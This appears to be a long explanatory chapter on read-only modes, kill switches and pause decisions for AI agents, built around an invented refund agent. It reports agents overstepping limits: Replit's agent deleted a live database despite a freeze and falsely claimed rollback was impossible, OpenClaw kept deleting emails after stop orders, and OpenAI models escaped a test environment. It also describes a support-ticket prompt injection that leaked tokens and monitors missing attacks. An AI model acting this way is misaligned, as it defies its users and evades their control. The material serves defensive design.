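Supabase, a company that hosts databases, offers a connector for agents with a read-only mode that runs every query under a read-only database role. Because that role covers only the database, the mode also disables 11 other tools, including those for pausing a project, deploying code and deleting a development copy. The mode is off unless the connection's address includes the setting `read_only=true`. A coding agent that can edit its own configuration file might be able to remove that setting, so the agent should not be able to change the file.

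An agent in read-only mode may still use a token that allows writing. Developers who connect to Supabase through an OAuth app they create by hand must grant it write access to every available scope, even if they plan to use read-only mode. The connector can still refuse changes, but anyone who obtains the token may be able to make changes without going through the connector.

A read replica is a copy of the database that is continually updated from the original but rejects writes from every account that connects to it. It also keeps heavy queries off the original. Its data can be slightly old, so an order refunded two seconds ago may still appear unrefunded. This delay hardly matters when the agent is telling a customer where a parcel is, but it could lead the agent to refund the same order twice.

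The retailer should therefore put the limit in the payment service, the order system and the email service themselves.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to leave it alone. Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He discovered the deletion nine days into building an app.

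Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. His instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Lemkin had not realised that the development and live versions of the app shared a database. To build the app, the agent needed permission to change that database, and the same permission let it delete the live records. SaaStr says Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin could do little except repeat the instruction.

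The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, which is consistent with his post if he started the rollback himself. Neither account gives the number of restored records, but SaaStr describes the recovery as successful, so the lasting loss was probably small.

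Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days:

- **Separate databases:** Replit began to give each app one database for development and another for live data, and restricted the agent to the development one by default.
- **Easier recovery:** it added one-click restoration and gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation, so that it could tell users about rollbacks.
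- **Planning mode:** users would be able to discuss an app with the agent without letting it change anything.

The separation matters mainly because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. SaaStr doubted that planning mode would enforce a freeze, which seems reasonable because planning mode limits the agent only while the user stays in it, whereas a freeze should also hold when someone goes back to building.

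Replit now says that its agent reads the live database through a replica and cannot modify it. But the agent can change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. Even so, if the agent has renamed a column and the user fails to confirm the rename, publishing deletes the data in that column. Replit therefore combines read-only mode for live data with a test copy and a draft mode for structural changes, but the draft mode still depends on the user checking those changes carefully.

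### Leaks through read access

Security researchers object that the name "read-only" is misleadingly comforting, and they have a point, because an agent that can read secrets can leak them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by researchers at General Analysis in which an attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the coding agent Cursor. When a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent reads the instructions, looks up a private table of access tokens, and copies the contents into a reply that the attacker can see.

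Read-only mode would have blocked the last step of this attack, because adding a reply changes the database, but Cursor could still have read the tokens. If Cursor could also open web pages, it could send the tokens out by including them in a URL. A stolen token may also allow changes in another system, so an attacker can use an agent that is read-only in one system to alter records in another.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) largely accepts the criticism. It describes prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode, though it adds that no customer had reported a leak through the connector. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model to ignore any commands inside them, and had tested classifiers to spot dangerous text. Both reduced the risk but did not remove it.

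Supabase currently advises developers to connect agents to development projects that contain no real data, and never to production data. It also advises them never to give the connector to customers, because it works with the developer's permissions. But the same page says that developers who must connect to real data should use read-only mode, limit the connection to one project and switch off tools they don't need. Supabase probably includes this exception because developers connect agents to real data anyway.

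The retailer can't follow the stricter advice, because its agent has to read real orders to answer questions about them, but it can limit which orders the agent reads. Some databases offer row-level security, which adds a condition to every query so that an account sees only certain rows, such as one customer's orders. In the General Analysis demonstration, Cursor used a role that bypasses this protection. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) notes that PostgreSQL and SQL Server have row-level security built in while MySQL does not, and that a workaround for MySQL recovers most, but not all, of the protection. How well a company can contain an agent may therefore depend on which database it already uses.

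*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) points out that limits on single queries can miss a leak that builds up over several. Suppose an agent may report average refunds for groups of ten or more customers but never for one person. It reports an average of $40 for ten customers, then $45 for the same ten plus one more. Both answers obey the rule, but the totals are $400 and $495, so the eleventh customer received $95.

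*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues for controlling where data flows, including by keeping untrusted text from the database out of the model's prompt. The refund agent can't avoid such text altogether, because it has to read customers' complaints. Controlling where information goes afterwards is more practical. OpenAI uses a check that detects when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The check either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

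Read-only mode stops the agent from making harmful changes, such as deleting the orders or paying out the day's takings. It also stops an attacker from stealing information if his only way of getting it out was through a change to the database. But it does little for secrecy unless the retailer also limits what the agent can read and where it can send anything. The refund agent is fairly safe if it can read only the logged-in customer's orders and reply only to that customer. A customer who hijacks it then learns only what he could have found in his own account.

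### Switching the refund agent to read-only

Suppose the retailer decides at 2 p.m. to put its refund agent in read-only mode. The switch takes six steps.

1. **Refuse new changes.** The payment service and the order system restrict the agent's account to look-ups, the email service refuses its messages, and the token issuer stops issuing refund tokens.
2. **Settle work in progress.** Separate recovery software checks each unfinished refund under its idempotency key, then completes or reverses it.
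3. **Hold the queue.** Refunds and emails that are waiting to go out stay where they are, and the website records new claims.
4. **Tell customers.** A notice explains that refunds will take longer than usual.
5. **Keep answering questions.** The agent looks up orders and replies on the web page, where the customer has logged in.
6. **Return by stages.** The agent regains its permissions a few at a time.

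Switching an agent to read-only mode partway through a task creates a need for recovery software, which engineers could easily overlook. If the agent has marked the kettle order as refunded and booked a courier but not yet paid, it can no longer finish the job. It also can't undo the first two steps, because undoing them requires making changes. The recovery software therefore needs its own identity and permissions. It should contain no AI model, because a model might share the fault that led to the switch to read-only mode.

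If the retailer holds refunds for an hour and emails for 15 minutes, about 50 refunds and 42 emails will be waiting at 2 p.m. Whether to release them depends on the reason for switching to read-only mode. Before planned maintenance on the order system, they can go out as usual. If someone suspects the agent of making wrong decisions, staff should check the refunds and emails first. An email confirming a refund has to wait with the refund, or a customer will expect money that may never arrive.

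GitLab's maintenance mode has other gaps that are common in read-only modes. It refuses new changes, lets work in progress finish and displays a banner to users. However, background jobs keep running unless an administrator turns them off, and other programs can still write to the database because the restriction applies only in the application. The retailer has the same problem if, for example, a nightly program pays any refunds that the agent has approved.

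In this mode, some of GitLab's buttons appear to work when they haven't. When a user stars a project, for example, the button changes even though the system has refused the action. The refund agent could similarly mislead customers by writing "your refund is on its way" after the system has refused the action. The website should display the status of each claim from the payment service's records next to the agent's reply. It should also save the time of the claim, so that a customer who complains on the last day of the returns period doesn't lose the refund because of the delay.

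GitLab also stops creating alerts in maintenance mode, so nobody gets a warning if something else breaks. The retailer should keep its own logs and alerts working and choose its error messages carefully. GitLab refuses most changes with error 503, which usually means a service is unavailable. If the order system did the same whenever the agent tried to add a note, five refusals in a row could open a circuit breaker and block look-ups too. Labelling the refusals "not allowed" avoids this and gives the agent no reason to retry.

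The share of work the agent can still do in read-only mode depends on whether it is measured in requests or calls. Of the day's 2,000 requests, 600 end in a refund. If the other 1,400 need only an answer, the agent can still handle 70% of requests in full. If a tenth of those 1,400 also need a change of some kind, the figure falls to 63%. Of the 4,600 calls, only the 2,000 look-ups, or 43%, go ahead, because refunds are blocked and replies appear on the web page instead of being emailed. Customers waiting for refunds may care little that the agent can still track their parcels.

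When the fault is fixed, the retailer could start with ten refunds of up to $50 and have staff check each one before restoring the usual limits. Releasing every claim at once would be a mistake, because the refund agent would face the same burst of queued jobs that GitLab warns of when maintenance mode ends. After six hours, about 300 claims will be waiting. If the payment service allows 100 refunds an hour and 50 new claims arrive each hour, the backlog shrinks by 50 an hour and takes another six hours to clear.

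## Pausing, stopping and revoking: what each does

Read-only mode leaves the agent running. When the retailer needs its refund agent to do nothing, it can pause the agent, stop it or revoke its access. Pausing halts the agent's work but keeps its state so that it can resume later. Stopping ends the running work without keeping it ready to resume. Revoking access withdraws a credential or permission. Vendors call any of these a "kill switch", which makes it easy to assume that one includes the others.

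### What each leaves behind

Suppose the agent has marked the kettle order as refunded and booked a courier but has not yet paid the $50. It has also started a sub-agent (a second agent that handles part of the job) to write to the courier. The table shows what remains if the retailer takes only one of the three measures.

| What remains | Pause | Stop | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved state | Kept, ready to resume | Logs at best | Unchanged, and the agent may still be running |
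| Half-finished refund | Waits for the agent | Waits for someone to repair it | The agent tries to finish it and fails |
| Live tokens | Still work | Still work | Fail, after any revocation delay |
| Sub-agents | Carry on unless the pause covers them | Carry on unless the stop covers them | Carry on if they have their own credentials |
| Scheduled runs | Start on time unless someone disables them | Start on time unless someone disables them | Start, then fail at the first call |

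Okta, which sells identity management software, explains that to use its kill switch, an administrator must disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that authorises its access. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones, which are easy to overlook, keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

If the retailer revokes access without stopping the agent, the loop keeps running, the model bill keeps growing, and the agent may look for another way to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent did after a credential error. In an emergency, the retailer should usually revoke access first and then stop the agent, because revocation works even if the agent's software is malfunctioning.

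Whether a stop reaches sub-agents can depend on the command used. In OpenClaw, the personal agent from the gym incident, typing `/stop` in the chat ends the current work, clears the queue and cancels the sub-agents, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. If a program aborts the chat without naming a particular run, the sub-agents keep working. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background also continue after a stop. OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, with the number of sub-agents that stopped and the number that didn't.

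Cancelling a scheduled run does not stop later runs. ServiceNow Community, a user forum, lists cancelling a stuck run and deactivating the trigger that starts it as separate steps. If the retailer cancels a nightly job but leaves its trigger on, the job will start again the next night.

Ending a process may not end its work. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) studied 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a framework for writing agents, and ran 12 of them. Two of the 12 used LangGraph's production server. When the researchers stopped or replaced the container during a run, the server later picked up the saved run and completed it, 10 to 221 seconds after the interruption. This is useful after a crash, but it would be alarming if someone had stopped the container to halt a runaway agent. A stop therefore has to mark the run as cancelled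 in the saved record. OpenClaw does this, so a restart doesn't resume work that a person explicitly stopped.

A sudden stop can also leave paid resources running. Of 22 systems that created closed-off environments or other billable resources, 14 never released them or released them only in shutdown code, which does not run when the platform kills the process.

### Sizes of a pause

A pause can cover anything from one request to every agent in the company.

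| Size | What halts at the retailer | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The $50 refund for the kettle | One call looks wrong |
| One session | Everything the agent is doing for customer 5521 | That customer's message contains hostile instructions |
| One tool | All refunds, while look-ups continue | The payment service returns wrong amounts |
| One workflow | Claims for broken goods, while claims for late parcels continue | The rules for broken goods contain a mistake |
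| One agent | All five copies of the refund agent | The agent makes the same mistake with many customers |
| Every agent | The refund agent, the marketing agent and all the others | A shared credential or gateway may be in an attacker's hands |

The smallest pause that covers the fault does the least damage to the business, but choosing it requires knowing where the fault is. If nobody knows yet, it is safer to start with a larger pause and narrow it later.

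Many products don't offer all these options. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four agents that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Some agents without documented controls may still have a stop button, but that is little help to an employee who can't find instructions for it.

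MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, introduced Agent Kill Switch in 2026. In its marketing, MuleSoft says the product can stop a single request, a session, an agent instance or a whole tenant, which is everything belonging to one customer organisation. In an earlier announcement, MuleSoft offered a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts traffic immediately. It also promised that killing an agent revokes its tokens at once.

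MuleSoft's product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a quarantine that an operator applies after reviewing a flagged agent. Quarantine blocks the agent's identity at the model proxies, which are the checkpoints between agents and their models. It works only on gateways that customers run themselves. According to the documentation, it covers only proxies to which an administrator has applied the kill-switch policy, although the marketing describes a simultaneous block across every proxy. The quarantine steps do not include revoking tokens for other services.

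Without its model, the refund agent can't decide on a new action. But ordinary software around the model might keep retrying a refund the agent had already requested, and anyone with a copy of the payment token could still use it. The retailer would need to block the tools as well.

ServiceNow, which sells business process software, makes a broader claim for its AI Control Tower. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that chief executive Bill McDermott promised the ability to pause, redirect or stop any agent in a company with a single action. In a staged demonstration in May 2026, a pricing agent received hidden instructions to set shipping to $1 and not log the change. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions and opened a security incident. The switch also disables access to models and tools through ServiceNow's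 gateway, according to The Letter Two (2026).

Like any gateway, this one can't block a direct call made with a forgotten token, such as the one at PocketOS. Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond Control Tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* describes ServiceNow's plan to shut down AI outside its own platform as ambitious and technically very challenging. McDermott's example of why a kill switch is needed was a database deletion that took nine seconds, which is too fast for anyone to stop with a button.

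### A clean pause

A clean pause leaves no job in an unknown state. For the refund agent it takes six steps.

1. **Stop new work.** The website records new requests instead of passing them to the agent, and engineers disable its scheduled runs.
2. **Block new writes at the gateway.** The gateway refuses every change except those needed to finish a job already in progress, which it recognises by the order number.
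3. **Finish or compensate for the current step.** If the agent has requested a refund but received no reply, its software checks with the payment service. A job that can't finish within a few minutes goes through its compensating steps, as in a saga.
4. **Save the state.** The software stores the conversation, the completed steps, the idempotency keys, any pending approvals and a list of sub-agents on another machine.
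5. **Cancel child tasks.** It ends every sub-agent, background command and pending retry, confirms that each has ended, and adds any late results to the saved record.
6. **Keep the evidence.** Engineers copy the logs, the text the model received and the replies from its tools before anyone replaces the container, because replacement deletes the files inside it.

Little needs cleaning up at any one moment. If the 2,000 daily requests arrive over twelve hours and each takes two minutes, about six are in progress on average, and one or two of those involve a refund.

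The time limits still have to match. LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds for running work to finish after it receives a shutdown signal, but Docker, which runs the containers, kills the process after 10 seconds by default. Mastouri and colleagues could check this setting in eight deployments, and all eight had kept the 10-second limit. A clean shutdown could therefore fail whenever running work needed more than 10 seconds, even though both products worked as documented.

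### When to cut access at once

A clean pause makes sense only if the agent can do little harm while it finishes. Cutting access immediately is better when

r × L × d > n × c

where r is the number of wrong actions a minute that still get through during a clean pause, L the loss from each, d the length of the pause in minutes, n the number of jobs left half-finished by an immediate cut, and c the cost of repairing one. Suppose a fault produces ten wrong $50 refunds a minute and the gateway can't tell them from legitimate jobs in progress. A three-minute clean pause then costs $1,500, while repairing two half-finished refunds might take $20 of staff time. Before planned maintenance r is zero, so there is no reason to cut.

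The formula leaves out harm that money cannot repair. If the agent is emailing customers' addresses to strangers, the retailer should cut its access without using the formula. The retailer should do the same if an attacker has hijacked the agent, because letting it finish the current step may complete the attack. It should also cut access if someone has stolen the agent's credentials, because the thief can still use them while the agent is paused.

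MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a switch that immediately refuses every tool call passing through a company's gateway. Open sessions fail on their next request, but administrators can still log in and turn the gateway back on. After an immediate cut, recovery software and staff have to settle the unfinished jobs, and someone has to collect the evidence.

### How agents save their progress

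An agent can resume only if its software recorded how far it had got. A workflow engine, which runs a job as a series of recorded steps, usually does this with either checkpoints or an event log. An engine that uses checkpoints, such as LangGraph, saves snapshots as the work progresses and resumes from the latest one. An engine that uses an event log adds each event to a permanent list and reconstructs the agent's position from it. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) gives the example of Managed Agents, a hosted system in which a failed agent restarts and continues from the last recorded event.

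Neither method helps if the record exists only in the computer's working memory. Mastouri and colleagues were able to assess 56 systems that paused for human input, and found that 23 of them (41%) would lose the paused run on an ordinary restart. A manager who went to approve a refund after a restart could find no trace of the request. Some developers had set up a permanent database but never connected it to the agent's saved state. The sample consisted of open-source projects, so companies with dedicated engineers may do better.

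Saved state also doesn't guarantee the agent will resume correctly. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks using ordinary code in place of a model, and counted each external action in a separate record.

| Framework | What happened on resuming |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | No repeated work after a pause for approval, but completed work ran again after a crash |
| CrewAI, with its checkpoint feature | Completed work ran again, although the documentation promises otherwise |
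| LlamaIndex Workflows, when waiting for an event | Work before the wait ran again, as the documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.x | After a crash in the middle of a step, it could not resume |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Restoring the same state twice repeated nothing |

The CrewAI result is the most worrying because the saved state looked correct. The framework had rebuilt the state from its starting values, so its internal counter showed the right total, while the separate record showed that the action had happened twice. If that action had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, and the agent's own records would not have shown it. An idempotency key at the payment service would prevent the second charge.

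Approvals can go wrong too. When two processes resumed the same paused LangGraph step simultaneously, the approved action ran twice in all ten trials. In another test, Khan resumed a step with the answer "yes", then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph stored the "no" but returned the result of the "yes". So if Maria approves a $250 refund and then tries to change her answer, her correction may have no effect and produce no error. Khan built a tool that fixes several of these faults, so he has some interest in finding them, but he tested exact versions from July 2026 and the results don't depend on a model's unpredictable behaviour. The tests can't show how often such failures occur in live businesses.

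### What to recheck before resuming

The world changes while an agent is paused. If the refund agent resumes the kettle job after three hours, its saved state still contains an unpaid refund, but an employee may have paid the customer in the meantime. Before the agent acts, its software should check:

- **The facts:** whether the order still exists, what the customer paid and whether anyone has already refunded it.
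- **The permissions:** whether the agent and the customer may still do this, under today's limits.
- **The approval:** whether it is still valid, covers exactly this action and remains unused.
- **Uncertain actions:** whether any call that went unanswered before the pause took effect.

Saved permissions are particularly risky. If the retailer lowered the agent's limit from $200 to $100 because of the fault, a job that resumes under its old permissions could still pay $200. OpenClaw guards against this when a sub-agent resumes after a restart by checking the current role, device and access of the person who authorised it, while keeping the original restrictions. The saved record contains no credentials and cannot authorise anything by itself. If the person no longer has access, the work does not continue, but someone can still inspect the results.

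Restoring an agent's exact state can also be dangerous. MuleSoft promises that one command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze. That suits a false alarm, but if a hostile message caused the problem, the restored state includes that message. The agent would read it again on its next pass and might repeat the attack. After a suspected hijacking, it is safer to discard the conversation and start again from the order record and the customer's claim.

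### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026 the AI agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, and she could not stop it from her phone. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting emails, and one of its commands included the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it manually. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot.

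Yue blamed compaction for the lost instruction. In compaction, software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long for the model to take in. She had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out the rule about waiting for permission. Her explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the summary that would confirm it. A mail credential without permission to delete would have protected the emails whatever the summary contained.

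Her messages failed for a different reason. OpenClaw's software checks each message for certain exact phrases and aborts the work if it finds one. According to PC Gamer (2026), someone told Yue afterwards that "stop" by itself would have worked. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* explains that any other message sent during a run goes to the model as additional guidance at its next step. So her orders to stop apparently didn't abort the run and were just added to the text the model was already processing.

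OpenClaw's developers soon expanded the list. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to release notes reproduced by OpenClaw (2026), and the current list contains all three phrases Yue typed. But OpenClaw matches only whole messages against the list, so "stop deleting my emails" would still go to the model, and no list can cover everything a panicked user might type.

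The underlying problem is that orders and ordinary conversation share a channel. A stop control should bypass the model, for example through a button on a separate page that disables the agent's account at the mail service. Fixed commands can work if software intercepts them before they reach the model. According to Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands*, a message with an exact word such as `!help` after the agent's name triggers a set action instead of a normal reply. However, OpenClaw's instructions for ending a background process are to ask the agent to run a kill command, so stopping the process still depends on the agent.

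The case for a separate control doesn't depend on Yue's account, since OpenClaw's documentation confirms how it handles other messages. The PC Gamer writer wondered whether her story was real, because she never seems to have tried "stop" on its own. TechTarget also advises keeping the switch outside the agent's reasoning, but its reason, that an agent able to ignore a kill command will do so, is overstated. Agents often obey, and an agent with no tendency to resist can still fail to stop if its software treats the order as another message.

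TechTarget also points out that the agent may lose contact with the system that controls the switch. One solution is to give the agent a permit that expires every minute unless the control system renews it. If the connection fails, the agent halts within a minute. However, a fault in the control system also halts healthy agents, so this arrangement suits payments better than order look-ups.

### A switch that caused an outage

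A stop switch is software, and using it can break something else. On 5 December 2025, websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault through these steps.

1. Engineers were gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw.
2. An internal testing tool could not cope with the change. Since it had no effect on customers, they decided to turn it off.
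3. They used a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly. The switch relied on a configuration system that reached every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout.
4. The testing rules had an action called "execute", which runs another set of rules. Nobody had ever used the kill switch on a rule of that type.
5. The software correctly skipped the rule. But a later piece of code expected a result from it, found none and failed, so every request to the affected websites returned an error.

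The engineers followed their standard procedure, and the switch had worked several times before. The faulty code had gone unnoticed for years because it failed only in a situation that had never arisen. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) describes this as being burned by a system designed to improve reliability. Pausing the refund agent could trigger a similar fault if, say, the website crashed when the agent's reply came back empty.

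Cloudflare now rolls out most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something breaks. A pause has to take effect faster than that, but even a few seconds of checking might help. The retailer could pause one of the agent's five copies, check for five seconds that the website still works, and then pause the other four. If all five together pay ten wrong refunds a minute, the other four will pay an average of less than one during the check, costing about $33. This would catch a fault that appears immediately, such as Cloudflare's, but not one that takes an hour to develop.

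Safer procedures also need testing. Another Cloudflare outage, on 20 February 2026, began with a change meant to replace a risky manual process as part of the same safety programme (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Rehearsing the switch

MuleSoft advises customers to practise killing and restoring an agent outside production, so that the first real use isn't also the first attempt. Cloudflare's outage suggests a stricter rule of rehearsing every size of pause with every tool and type of job it might affect, because success with one type is little evidence that the pause will work with another. The retailer should start in a test environment and then repeat the rehearsal in production at a quiet hour, since the test copy may have different settings.

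It should time each part separately.

| What to time | What a long delay may reveal |
|---|---|
| From the alarm until someone opens the switch | The person on duty can't log in or find the right page |
| From the order until each service accepts its last change | Tokens still work, or some calls bypass the gateway |
| From the order until the last sub-agent or background command ends | The stop does not cover child tasks |
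| From the order until another machine can read the saved state | The state exists only in memory |
| From the order to resume until the first correct refund | The checks on facts and permissions are slow or missing |

The first delay, before anyone issues the command, is often the longest. In Cloudflare's outage, automatic alerts went off three minutes after the change, engineers reversed it 21 minutes later, and the reversal took one minute to reach every server. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in this outage and an earlier one, the company's own security systems blocked staff from tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services and, on 7 April 2026, ran a drill with more than 200 people. The retailer should likewise rehearse with its usual login system turned off and the person on duty using only a phone.

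A good rehearsal also includes attempts to make the pause fail. Engineers can restart the server while a refund awaits approval, then check that the request survives. They can have two processes resume the same refund at once and check that only one payment goes out. While the agent is paused, an employee can pay one of its test refunds by hand, and someone can withdraw one of its permissions. When the agent resumes, it should not pay that refund again or use the old permission.

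Even after 20 flawless rehearsals, the switch could still fail up to about 15% of the time, by the same 3 / n rule that applies to testing a substitute model. The retailer therefore needs a second way to cut off the agent, one that shares as little as possible with the first. If the main switch blocks calls at the gateway, the second could disable the agent's account at the payment service, using instructions and a login that staff can reach when the gateway is down.

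## Deciding when to pause, and who decides

However well a pause switch works, someone has to decide to use it, usually before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. Pausing makes financial sense when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing. The lowest chance at which a pause is worthwhile, the pause threshold, is therefore C / L.

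Suppose an alert suggests that the refund agent is paying ten wrong $50 refunds a minute. If the alert is right and nobody would stop the agent for 40 minutes without a pause, the retailer would lose $20,000. If a pause costs $500, mostly in staff time, it is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is right exceeds $500 / $20,000, or 2.5%. The retailer should pause even if it believes there is a 97% chance that the alert is false.

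L is the loss that a pause can still prevent, so it excludes money already paid out. Tight limits make the decision less urgent. If the payment service limits refunds to $5,000 an hour, for example, L falls to $5,000 and the threshold rises to 10%.

The retailer can estimate p from the alarm's record. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, and the alarm goes off in 90% of the hours with a fault and 1% of those without one. When it goes off, the chance of a real fault is

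(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%

Pausing for every alarm is the right policy, even though about 11 in 12 are false. Over 1,000 hours, the retailer would spend about $5,400 on pauses and avoid about $18,000 in losses. But staff who have seen ten false alarms in a row tend to ignore the eleventh.

### What the calculation leaves out

Like the formula for cutting access at once, this calculation counts only the retailer's own financial losses. A leaked address may cost the retailer a few hundred dollars in goodwill but endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. The retailer could add an amount for harm to others, but any figure would be a guess.

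It also fails when nobody can put an upper limit on the loss. If the worst case is a $50 million loss, a $500 pause is worthwhile once the chance of that loss exceeds 0.001%, and no one can tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.01% chance. For an agent that can delete the customer database or release its own changes to live software, a fixed rule that certain signs always lead to a pause works better, however unlikely the worst explanation seems.

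Pausing an agent can also hurt other people. If the agent books ambulances or blocks cyberattacks, a ten-minute pause may do more harm than a suspected fault would.

### A payroll run with six minutes left

In another invented example, a company pays 2,000 employees an average of $2,500 each. An AI agent prepares the payments, and the bank collects the payment file at 5:00 p.m. on Friday. At 4:54 a monitor reports that the agent has changed the bank details of 40 employees in ten minutes. An attacker may have hijacked the agent to redirect their pay, or a local bank may have closed and its customers moved to other banks. The payroll manager puts the chance of an attack at 20%.

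An attack would cost 40 × $2,500, or $100,000. Stopping the run would delay pay for all 2,000 employees until Monday, which would cost $80,000 at $40 each for overdraft fees and staff time. The threshold is therefore $80,000 ÷ $100,000, or 80%, and she should let the run go ahead.

Holding only the 40 suspicious payments reverses the answer. The cost falls to $1,600 and the threshold to 1.6%, so she should clearly hold them, and the other 1,960 employees get paid on time. But she can do this only if the payroll software lets her take individual payments out of a run within six minutes. If it doesn't, the designers' mistake has left her with two bad options.

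She also has time to check before deciding. No money leaves before 5:00, so she can spend five minutes telephoning some of the 40. If three of them say they never changed their details, the chance of an attack probably passes 80%, and stopping the whole run would be justified if she had no way to hold individual payments. She doesn't have that time with the refund agent, because a real fault costs $500 for every minute she spends on the phone. If nobody responds to the alert, the software should remove the 40 payments at 4:59.

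Some errors don't call for a pause. If the agent had recorded zero hours for 40 people, stopping the payroll run would not get them their money any sooner. The company should let the run continue and pay them separately.

### What should trigger a pause

| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | Speed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume or spending limit | 20 refunds in five minutes | Two minutes for a fast fault; may never catch a slow one | Few, mainly product recalls and backlogs |
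| Error rate | Half of the last 20 calls fail | About three minutes | Many, because any tool outage sets it off |
| Odd sequence of actions | The agent pays without opening the order, or searches files for passwords | Sometimes before any harm | Many, because unusual requests look odd too |
| A person's report | A customer says she received an email about someone else's order | Hours or days | Varies, but the report usually contains details to check |

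A volume limit over a short period can trigger a pause much sooner than an hourly one. Suppose the limit is 20 refunds in five minutes. An agent making ten wrong refunds a minute reaches it after two minutes, when the loss is $1,000 instead of the $5,000 possible under the hourly limit. Ordinary traffic averages about four refunds in five minutes, so it would almost never reach 20 by chance. The hourly limit is still useful against slower, longer-lasting faults.

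Error rates detect broken tools well but often miss wrong decisions. For example, a $50 refund to the wrong customer counts as a successful call, so it slightly lowers the error rate.

Unusual sequences of actions give the earliest warning. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database first searched for a token it had no reason to use, and a rule against such searches could have halted it before the deletion. Fixed rules cover only the sequences that someone thought of, so AI companies also use models to look for suspicious behaviour, though these miss a good deal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when Anthropic's monitoring was shown 40 simulated attacks ten times each, it missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the attacks were specially designed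 for the test, so the results are a poor guide to how often monitoring misses ordinary mistakes.

People notice problems that no rule covers, but they tend to report the ones that hurt them. Customers will complain if a refund never arrives but have little reason to mention an extra $50.

Combining triggers reduces false alarms. If a second alarm is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the chance of a real fault rises from 8.3% with one alarm to about 89% with both. In practice, alarms often share causes, so the true figure would be lower. The retailer could still let one alarm pause refunds and require two before pausing the whole agent.

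### Automatic and human pauses

An automatic pause takes effect in seconds at any hour and doesn't depend on an employee being willing to interrupt the business. But it follows its rule even when the rule is wrong for the situation, such as during a product recall. A person can find out about the recall, but that takes time.

Whether to investigate before pausing the agent depends on how fast the losses grow. With an 8.3% chance of a fault that costs $500 a minute, each minute of investigation has an expected cost of about $41. After 12 minutes, the expected cost is about the same as that of a pause. If Maria, the customer-service manager, can rule out a fault by checking one page, she should do that first. If she needs to call an engineer, she should pause the agent before calling.

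For the refund agent, it makes sense for software to pause refunds when the agent reaches a volume limit, because the rule is clear and losses grow quickly. People can judge the odd sequences and the customers' reports, with a time limit on each decision.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described a new four-step rule for pausing OpenAI's own research.

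1. Automated monitors watch models that are using tools, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors' picking up the activity.
3. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

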